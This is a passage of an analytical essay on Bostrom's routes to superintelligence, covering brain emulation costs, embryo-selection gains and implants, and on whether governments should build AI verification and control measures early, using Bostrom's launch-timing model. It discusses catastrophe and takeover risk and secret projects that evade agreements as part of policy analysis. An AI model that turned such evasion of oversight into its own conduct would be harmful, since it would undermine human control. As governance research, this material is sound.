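Three of Bostrom's five paths start from the human brain: brain emulation, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. All three are far behind machine learning. Genetic enhancement could not produce an enhanced adult scientist before the 2040s, and brain-computer interfaces could not make much difference to an adult scientist's abilities.

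### What copying a brain requires

An emulation has to work like the original brain as well as sound like the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes in the writer's brain, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

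In the best-known plan, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as someone could copy a clock gear by gear without knowing how it keeps time. The engineers would need a record of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, which they would get in three steps.

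The first is scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly agreed that each point in the scan should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers, because the thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide.

The second step is translating the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the points where neurons connect. People then correct its mistakes. Working out how each neuron behaves is harder, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless without the rules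 for running it.

The third step is simulation. A computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings, which would need only a small share of the computing power. The power needed for the brain itself depends on how much detail the model must include. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain at normal speed, with a rough conversion to H100s that assumes each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

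| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Spiking neurons | Signals and connections of each neuron | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million |
| Metabolism | Chemical concentrations as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion |
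| Single molecules | Position and movement of every molecule | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

Most of the workshop's experts expected brain emulation to require a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism, but modeling metabolism would take ten million times as much computing power as modeling spiking neurons. At Berg and Ho's 2025 price of about $45,000 per H100 chip, the computing power for a spiking-neuron model would cost $45 million. An electrophysiological model would cost $450 billion and use most of the AI chips that existed in January 2026.

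Emulating a brain is possible only if the details below some level don't matter. According to Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones thinks a model would have to go down to molecules, which would make the project infeasible. Nobody can settle this yet, because no emulation of even a simple animal is good enough to test.

Memory may limit brain emulation before processing power does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain takes only about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a fraction of what one chip can do. But they estimate that it also takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a human brain modeled as spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, or about 28,000 of the same chips, and the chips would have to exchange data very quickly.

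Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy enough processing power for a spiking-neuron model by 2019 in their optimistic case and by 2042 in their cautious one. Hardware has become cheaper more slowly than in the optimistic case. If a dollar keeps buying 30 percent more computing power each year, the price of enough processing power will fall from $45 million to $1 million around 2040, so the cautious forecast may be about right.

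### From flies to people

In September 2026, scientists published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many.

| Animal | Neurons | What scientists had mapped at the level of synapses |
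|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | The whole brain, with corrections still under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain |

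Even in the mapped cubic millimeter of human brain, people had fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 of about 16,000 cells by 2025.

The cost of mapping has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a fall toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $86 billion. A large state or a few of the largest companies could afford that. However, the fly and fish brains behind the trend are much easier to map than mammal brains, whose neurons are larger and more tangled.

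Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years, and their models still reproduce only some of its behavior. Part of the reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't record what the neurons do. Researchers can study that only in a living brain, and they have never recorded every signal from at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. In mice they can follow about a million neurons, or a little over 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to keep lagging behind mapping, because only a dead brain can be kept under a microscope for years. They propose learning how structure determines behavior in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the rules to mammals.

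They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI already traces most of the neurons in brain maps, and more capable AI could do much of the remaining work. But if emulation depends on AI that is far better at science than people, it will probably arrive after superintelligence.

### What an emulation could do, and who would notice

A perfect emulation would begin as an ordinary human mind. Its advantages would come from being software, which its owner could copy, edit and speed up. But running a spiking-neuron model at ten thousand times normal speed, as in Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence, would take 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, or about 10 million H100s. A thousand copies at normal speed would need a tenth as much. The first emulations would therefore be more likely to resemble a large staff of talented people than one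 extremely fast thinker. With enough hardware and several subjective decades of research, that staff might still design something much smarter than itself.

Scanning would be the hardest part to hide. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so scanning one in five years would take almost 60,000 microscopes working at that speed. The scan would also produce more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of images. Faster methods may change this. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can reveal fine detail, has imaged whole mouse brains far more quickly, though not yet in enough detail to map every connection.

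A finished emulation would be much easier to hide. It would take up thousands of terabytes instead of billions, and anyone who stole a copy could run it in a data center that looked like any other. Outsiders would have the best chance of noticing the project during the years of scanning and animal experiments.

How much warning people would have before the first human emulation depends partly on whether scanning, computing power or knowledge of neurons is ready last. If it were computing power, researchers could run slow or partial human emulations first, and everyone could watch them improve. If only the rules for some type of neuron were missing, one discovery could turn a useless model into a working mind. For emulations at the level of spiking neurons, computing power is already closer to ready than scanning or knowledge of neurons, which makes a sudden arrival somewhat more plausible.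 But researchers would probably test the rules on mice first, and a working mouse emulation would be a very clear warning.

### The spillover into brain-inspired AI

Emulation appeals to some people concerned about AI because a faithful copy of a decent person would presumably have that person's values. Bostrom worries, as he explained in The Conversation, that research toward emulation would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to a crude, distorted copy of a human mind, and only then to a faithful one.

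He reasons that an emulation has to get a great many biological details right, whereas an AI engineer can borrow one useful principle and ignore the rest. For example, a partial map might reveal how the brain learns a new face from a single glance. Engineers could build that method into an AI system long before anyone had copied a whole brain. The system might then become very capable even though it lacked human motives and its makers didn't understand it well. Funding emulation for the sake of safety could therefore hasten the kind of AI the funder was trying to avoid.

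Sandberg and Bostrom's own plan suggests one reason for doubt, which is that engineers who can copy a brain without understanding it may learn few principles that anyone could borrow. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that building an emulation would in practice require some understanding of what the brain's parts do, if only to know which data to collect.

The worry also matters less than it did in 2014. Companies have built very capable AI with little help from brain maps, so a spillover from brain research would now improve an existing technology instead of creating a new one. So far, machine learning has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. A brain-inspired method that let AI learn with far less data or computing power would still be important, particularly to a secret project short of chips.

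AI researchers never had much faith in emulation as a route. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed experts on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, none of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, compared with 46 percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence.

### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

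Better nutrition can raise intelligence a little, and average test scores rose by about 3 IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Bostrom expected larger gains from genetics. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and a clinic can test each embryo's DNA before the parents choose one. If the test also predicted intelligence, they could choose the embryo with the highest score.

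Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the benefit in a 2014 paper, whose figures appear in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The average gain over an embryo chosen at random is

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × spread among embryos

If embryos' predicted IQs follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so choosing the best of 10 embryos gains about 11.5 points and choosing the best of 100 gains about 19, which is less than twice the benefit from ten times as many embryos.

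A spread of 7.5 points is what one would expect if a perfect test captured genetic differences that account for half the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and only half of the genetic variation occurs between siblings. The formula is then

spread among embryos = 15 × √(share of IQ variation that the test predicts ÷ 2)

Real genetic scores explain much less than half of the variation in cognitive ability. Around 2014, the best explained about 2 percent. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a recent score that explains 16.4 percent among participants in UK Biobank, a large British medical database.

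| Share of IQ variation predicted | Spread among embryos | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (matches Shulman and Bostrom) | 7.5 points | 11.5 points | 19 points |
| 33% | 6.1 points | 9.4 points | 15 points |
| 16.4% (recent score) | 4.3 points | 6.6 points | 11 points |
| 2% (scores around 2014) | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 4 points |

The 33 percent row corresponds to an estimate in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common genetic variants could explain at most that share of the variance in scores on the intelligence tests then in use.

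Even 6.6 points is probably too high for the recent score. Some genetic scores partly reflect differences between families, such as wealth, which can't help parents choose among their own embryos. In tests on pairs of siblings, this score was about 88 percent as strong as in the general population, which lowers the gain to 5.8 points. It was also about two-thirds as strong in African Americans. The developers think that short, unreliable IQ tests make the score look weaker than it is, and correcting for that would raise the gain to about 7 points. They keep the scoring formula secret because it belongs to a commercial product, but a score built from public data gave similar results.

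A gain of 6 points is about as much as average IQ scores rose over two decades of the twentieth century, without any genetic selection. It is also only an average, and siblings' IQs vary so much for other reasons that the chosen child would score lower than a randomly chosen sibling roughly three times in ten.

### What clinics sell

Parents can already buy such tests. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the American company Herasight predicts IQ, height and longevity, and that Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye color and left-handedness. Orchid Health predicts only health risks. Small (2026), in *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ*, puts the price of these services at up to $50,000.

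ASRM (2025), the American professional society for reproductive medicine, concluded that clinics should not offer tests based on many genes outside research studies. It thinks that the test scores may mislead parents about what genes can predict and that diet, lifestyle and medical care also matter. Its committees looked at diseases such as diabetes rather than IQ, but the same criticisms apply to intelligence, which depends on very many genes and on upbringing.

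*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates families choosing among ten embryos when genes account for only 14 percent of the variation within families, instead of the half that Shulman and Bostrom's spread implies. For IQ, the formula would then give a gain of about 6 points even with a perfect test. If the 14 percent figure is right, today's best polygenic score is already close to the limit, and more data would not help much.

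Most IVF patients also have far fewer than 100 usable embryos, and many embryos don't lead to a birth. Even with a gain of 19 points, an otherwise average child would have an IQ of 119. About one person in ten already exceeds that, so choosing once among a couple's embryos can't lead to superintelligence.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

Iterated embryo selection could in theory go much further. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. Choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds would add about 58 IQ points if every round worked as well as the first, but later rounds would add less as useful genetic variation ran out. Bostrom suggested that genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose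 average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from human embryonic stem cells. The children would also be less closely related to the couple who raised them, and laboratories would need many donors to avoid the effects of inbreeding. Nobody knows whether a genetic score developed on ordinary people would still work for combinations of genes that have never occurred before.

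Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. According to *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016), it has the advantage that it could work on a single embryo, whereas selection needs many to choose from. But each common variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, so a large gain would require many edits, each of which could go wrong. Researchers also often know only that a variant lies near the one that matters, so they could edit the wrong variant and achieve nothing.

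All genetic methods take about a generation to have an effect. A child conceived this way at the end of 2026 would be about 13 in 2040, when superintelligence arrives even in the slowed-down scenario of *Plan A*. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

A government could hide the clinical work fairly easily. More than 100,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2024, so a few hundred enhanced children would not stand out. Keeping the secret until they grew up would be harder. At a leak rate of 0.1 percent per person per year, a program known to 100 people would have about a 14 percent chance of staying secret for 20 years. The children would also have to work somewhere, and rivals would have had 20 years to build better AI.

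### Brain-computer interfaces

*SRG 4* summarizes several of Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants will lead to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause serious harm, so a healthy person would need to expect a large benefit. Most of the imagined benefits, such as perfect recall and fast arithmetic, are already available from a phone. Our eyes also take in information faster than we can make sense of it, so a faster connection would not speed up our understanding. If an implant delivered a textbook in one second, a student could still need a month to understand it.

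People also could not simply download knowledge from one another. Each brain stores ideas in its own way, so the pattern of activity that represents "inflation" in an economist's brain would mean nothing in a pianist's. A device that translated between the two brains would need to understand both.

Implants in use today mainly restore abilities that people have lost. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralyzed people control computers and robot arms, and give some people who can't speak a way to communicate. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that an implant let a woman with ALS communicate at 62 words a minute. That was a large improvement for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

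An implant could connect a person to a powerful AI system, but most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The same system could work alone, or with a person through a screen, without surgery. A secret implant program would need only a hospital and a few volunteers, so it could be very hard to detect. But that secrecy matters little for superintelligence unless implants can do much more than Bostrom expected.

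### Better people to build or govern AI

Enhancement might still matter because of the people it produced. Bostrom thought the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to make humans more capable first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that smarter computer scientists would build superintelligent machines sooner, but thought having more competent people manage the transition would be worth losing some time.

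A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If everyone's IQ rose by 6 points, the share of people above 145 would be about three and a half times as large. But IVF accounts for only around 3 percent of American births. If all parents using IVF chose the best of ten embryos for intelligence, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 7 percent.

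Intelligence may also not be what the builders and overseers of AI most lack. As one member of Grace's reading group pointed out, smarter people can think of more dangerous ideas as well as better safeguards. The companies now racing to build superintelligence already employ many exceptionally clever people, and several of their leaders have asked for a slowdown but have not been able to arrange one. Higher IQs would help with the technical problem of controlling AI, but rivals who don't trust one another could keep racing however intelligent they were.

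Better institutions are the more promising part of Bostrom's suggestion because adults can change them without waiting for a new generation. Genetic enhancement could help only if AI development slowed for several decades, and today's adults would have to arrange that slowdown themselves.

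## The argument from many routes to early control

If superintelligence could arrive in several ways, that may seem a good reason to prepare for it early. As a series of premises, the argument is:

1. Several routes to superintelligence could work.
2. This makes superintelligence more likely to arrive than if there were only one route.
3. Blocking one route leaves the others open and may speed them up.
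4. At least one route could give little warning.
5. Control measures take time to build.

The conclusion is that people should start building control measures before they know superintelligence is close. These measures include rules, monitoring, and agreements between companies or governments.

### Which steps are Bostrom's

Bostrom makes the first two claims himself. He ends his chapter on the paths to superintelligence by saying that having many paths should make us more confident that somebody will eventually reach it, since a dead end on one path would not stop progress on another.

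He also makes the claim about warning. If a takeoff lasted hours or days, he writes, the outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations people had already made. If it lasted months or years, governments could use existing institutions but would not have time to create new ones. His book includes a small example of why preparation matters, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading drove American share prices down within minutes. A safeguard already built into the market, which nobody could have designed during the crash, halted trading in an important contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

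The preparation Bostrom has in mind is mostly work on the control problem, the technical problem of getting a superintelligence to do what its makers intend. He thought several more decades of research would make an intelligence explosion much safer. Brundage agrees that the problem is hard enough to justify serious research even if highly intelligent machines are decades away.

Research is a much less demanding recommendation than rules and inspections, because a few dozen people can study AI safety without anyone else changing what they do. The case for early agreements comes mostly from later writers, such as Kokotajlo's group.

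### Whether more routes make arrival more likely

The benefit of having several routes depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that machine learning has a 50 percent chance of eventually producing superintelligence, and that brain emulation and the enhancement of human minds have a 10 percent chance each. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59.5 percent.

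But brain emulation and enhancement might succeed only in worlds where machine learning succeeds too. In that case they add nothing, and the chance is still 50 percent. A single formula covers both cases:

chance of arrival = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Here *p* is the chance that the main route works, and *q* is the chance that some other route works if the main one fails.

| How the routes are related | *q* | Chance of arrival |
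|---|---|---|
| The others succeed only if machine learning does | 0% | 50% |
| All three are independent | 19% | 59.5% |
| No two ever succeed together | 40% | 70% |

The routes to superintelligence are more closely linked than a review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab suggests when it calls them "largely independent of one another". Machine learning and brain emulation both need enormous amounts of cheap computing power, so a war that destroyed the world's chip factories would set back both. The human brain is also a reason to expect success with either, because it shows that a physical object can be intelligent. On the other hand, if machine learning stalled, some of its money might go to brain research and raise *q*.

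The larger objection is that machine learning is now so far ahead that the other routes hardly matter. If *p* were 10 percent, two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would raise the total to 27 percent. If *p* were 90 percent, they would raise it only to 92 percent. The other routes add even less to the chance of superintelligence by 2040, which is too soon for enhanced children to have grown up.

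Counting secret and distributed development as extra routes would still not support the premise. Someone who gave "AI", "secret AI" and "distributed AI" independent chances of 50 percent each would calculate an 87.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but they would be counting the same technology three times.

The objection defeats this premise but does little to weaken the rest of the argument. Even in the independent case, raising the probability from 50 to 59.5 percent increases the expected benefit of a precaution by only about a fifth, so if preparing for a catastrophe is sensible at 59.5 percent, it is nearly always sensible at 50 percent.

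### What happens when one route is closed

Bostrom's remark about dead ends concerns technical obstacles, not bans. He rejects what he calls the futility objection, which is the argument people often make that banning a technology is pointless because someone will develop it anyway. He argues that even if people will eventually develop every important technology they can, rules and funding can still affect when a technology arrives, who builds it and what protections exist by then. He also notes that scientists rarely call more funding for their own field futile, although by the same reasoning other countries would have done the work anyway.

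The illustrative numbers support him. If a perfectly enforced ban ended machine learning, the other two routes would still have a combined 19 percent chance. If researchers and investors then moved to those routes and doubled each one's chance to 20 percent, the combined chance would rise to 36 percent. The ban would speed up the alternatives, as the premise says, but still reduce the overall chance from 59.5 percent to 36 percent.

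Such a large shift is unlikely in any case. Few machine-learning engineers know how to scan a brain, and limits on chips would slow emulation too. Engineers could switch much more easily to another kind of AI. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that limits on large data centers would leave researchers free to find and publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of such research, as the United States has restricted knowledge about military radar since the Second World War. An *AI 2040* author replied that limits on what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

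To close the algorithmic route, the reader also wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant found a more awkward problem with this proposal, which is that both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm as soon as anyone discovered it, and each could then run it in secret.

The biological routes matter more if a ban lasts for generations. Bostrom expected enhanced people to play a growing part if machine superintelligence did not arrive until after the middle of the century.

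### Warning time and preparation time

People need to act before a warning only if preparing takes longer than the warning lasts:

head start needed = preparation time − warning time

If the result is zero or less, they can afford to wait for the warning.

Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring declared data centers would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires states to build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centers.

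Those estimates are for equipment. Governments would also have to agree on what to check, which could take longer. Formal talks on a nuclear test ban, for example, began in 1958 but didn't lead to a treaty until 1963.

The table assumes a total of three years, two for equipment and one for negotiation. The warning times are also illustrative.

| Case | Warning | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced children who must grow up first | 20 years | None |
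| AI that improves in public view over five years | 5 years | None |
| AI that improves in public view over one year | 1 year | 2 years |
| An explosion of a few months inside a company that announces it afterwards | None | 3 years |

Brain emulation probably belongs near the top of the table. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it was at least about fifteen years away because it required so many laborious steps, whereas an unexpected idea could speed up AI at any time. The premise about warning therefore depends almost entirely on AI, especially AI that improves where outsiders can't see it.

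In one sense the warning has already come. As of December 2026, newspapers report on dangerous unreleased models, and companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. But nobody knows how much time is left. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks current trends point to superintelligence within a few years, and his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Alexander estimates that monitoring equipment would take one to two years of full effort, so if engineers began in January 2027, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. If governments waited for full automation and it came on Kokotajlo's median date, the equipment would be ready at the end of 2029 or 2030. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

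These dates leave almost no spare time, even without counting time for negotiations. They could easily be wrong by several years, but preparing too late is the worse mistake, because a government may then have no way to check an agreement when it most wants one. Preparing too early only wastes some money on equipment.

### Rules that come too soon

Early measures can be the wrong ones. Bostrom himself expected that if a takeoff lasted decades, most earlier preparations would become obsolete because people would think of better solutions. A government that had acted on his 2014 belief that AI research needed only a personal computer might have licensed programmers and ignored data centers, which turned out to matter far more. Today's focus on chips could look equally misguided if somebody found a way to build AI without them.

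A more serious worry is that a bad institution might outlast its purpose. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause in AI development could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Rules might create paperwork without reducing danger. Strong enforcement could move the world toward totalitarianism, and a pause meant to be short could become permanent.

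He compares the last danger, endless postponement, to deciding to swim but repeatedly putting off the first step into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge might think "not today". He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single dominant developer or international body can decide alone.

A good reply to much of this is that people can build the means of control without using them yet. A government could pay for monitoring equipment, practice inspections with a rival and draft an agreement while leaving AI companies free to carry on. If the technology changed, the government would have lost the money it spent on equipment, but it would not have held up useful research or given an agency sweeping powers.

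The reply is weaker against the fear of tyranny, because equipment built for inspecting data centers could also help a government spy on its opponents. Having the equipment also doesn't guarantee that officials would use it when it was needed.

Agreements also have a limited life, which is another reason not to make one too soon. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Iran's 2015 nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A deal that restricted AI long before there was much to restrict might collapse just as it became important.

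### Secret and careless developers

Restrictions may stop only the developers who obey them. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work into secret projects or toward less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a careful developer's superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless developer's has a 30 percent chance. A rule that stops only the careful developer triples the risk. If the careless developer uses safety research that reduces its risk by a tenth each year, the rule would have to delay the launch by more than ten years to bring the risk back to 10 percent.

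The risks of a pause depend on who has to stop. Bostrom expects the fewest side effects when a leading developer gives up some of its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads now last only a few months, so the pause can't be long. A single government can impose a longer pause on its own companies, but with a greater risk of militarizing AI or leaving the rules in place for too long. A worldwide ban with effective inspections leaves careless developers fewer places to go, but he thinks it is also the most likely to become permanent.

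This objection is strong against a rule that binds one company or country, but much weaker against early work on verification, because governments need verification to stop rivals from continuing in secret. Without verification, they would have to choose between trusting one another and racing.

### The cost of delay

Delaying superintelligence can lead to more deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease deciding whether to have an operation that may also be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure diseases and reverse aging.

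His paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase the average remaining lifespan as long as

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

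The chance of killing everyone would have to be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

It may be better to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death today (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

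(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *r* = −ln(1 − yearly reduction in the danger). Working through the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the danger | Launch once the danger falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
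| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the danger starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

The alarming result is in the second column, where safety improves by 10 percent a year and the model's optimal launch has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. At that point, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would have survived the launch.

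Bostrom then allows the pace of safety work to vary. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by a year or so of slower gains. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails, rather than fix a date in advance.

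The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The case depends heavily on whose interests count, and the paper's model gives no weight to people who might be born later, all of whom would lose their chance of existing if humanity died out. Bostrom had planned to also analyze the timing from a wider perspective that includes them, but set this aside because of length. In an online discussion of the paper, he says that he would not endorse the narrower perspective "all-things-considered".

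His 2014 book looked at both. It distinguished state risks, which grow the longer people stay in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and launching superintelligence may be a step risk. Bostrom thought a decade's delay would add very little state risk and could make the step much safer when future generations were counted, but he already favored speed when only present people were. The 2026 paper develops the second view in detail and doesn't refute the first.

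Even if its premises are right, the paper is a better argument against a long delay than against early preparation. It recommends pausing once the finished system exists. With leads of a few months, no company could pause for a year unless its rivals did too, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Someone would have to develop a way to provide that proof before the pause began.

### Why a late agreement is worse at stopping cheats

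Hidden projects are more dangerous if an agreement begins late, which gives Kokotajlo's group another reason to want an early start. In *Plan A*, a hidden project would need 14 years to do the last year of the leading companies' work. If governments waited longer, the project would have less left to do.

| Time the leaders still needed when the deal began | Time a hidden project would need |
|---|---|
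| 2 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 14 years |
| 6 months | 7 years |
| 3 months | 3.5 years |

This simple extrapolation assumes that the hidden project starts with the leaders' technology and stays 14 times slower. If so, each month of delay shortens the agreement's protection by 14 months. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence of an intelligence explosion might get an agreement that offers less than one presidential term of protection.

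This is a strong reason to begin before AI does most AI research. It doesn't support starting as early as possible, because political support for a deal may not last 28 years and chips and algorithms will keep improving in the meantime. The argument also depends on the slowdown estimate, which is very uncertain.

### Technologies that anyone could use

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also supports early measures, but in a different way. He imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention. Making an atomic bomb happens to require scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted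 to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people today.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless certain conditions change. At present, no state can reliably stop every small group from doing something forbidden, states often fail to cooperate even when they all stand to lose, and people's motives vary widely. The remedies he considers include stronger global governance and much more effective policing, which might mean constant surveillance. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognizes that such powers could make tyranny easier.

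Superintelligence could become a technology of this kind if someone found a way to build it on ordinary computers. Governments would have to watch millions of people instead of a few hundred data centers, and they could not set up such monitoring within weeks. This is a reason to think about the problem early, and perhaps to slow the advances that would make superintelligence cheap to build. It is a poor reason to introduce mass surveillance now, because that would certainly do harm and might not be needed.

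Bostrom's 2014 book also offers an argument for developing superintelligence faster. A safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous inventions, such as engineered viruses or advanced nanotechnology, whereas those inventions would do nothing to make superintelligence safer. If one of them is likely to come soon, it may be better to have superintelligence first. That argument works only if the superintelligence is safe enough to protect people, and people would again have to work on making it safe beforehand.

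### If only one route were real

If brain emulation and genetic enhancement were impossible, and superintelligence could come only from large-scale machine learning, the first three premises would be false. But if a company could go from automated research to superintelligence in a few months, while inspectors needed three years to prepare, governments would still have to start preparing before they knew superintelligence was close.

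Suppose instead that a dozen routes to superintelligence were certain to work, and that each would give twenty years of clear public warning. There would be no need to hurry with any measure that took three years to build.

The argument therefore depends on there being a route that would give less warning than preparation requires and is likely enough to worry about. At present, only machine learning meets both conditions. The number of routes matters more for what control measures have to cover and how long they have to last. A ten-year agreement could focus on AI and largely ignore the other routes, but one meant to last until 2080 would need to address them too, because by then the first generation of genetically selected children would be middle-aged and human brain emulation might be feasible.

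## Which control measures reach which routes

Most of the rules on advanced AI now in force require companies to publish or report information. Some researchers want governments to go further and limit what anyone may build, and others would rely on the threat of sabotage. Nearly all of these measures were designed with large-scale machine learning in mind, so they cover some routes to superintelligence much better than others.

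### Disclosure laws and internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Depending on their size, developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send risk assessments to the state and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

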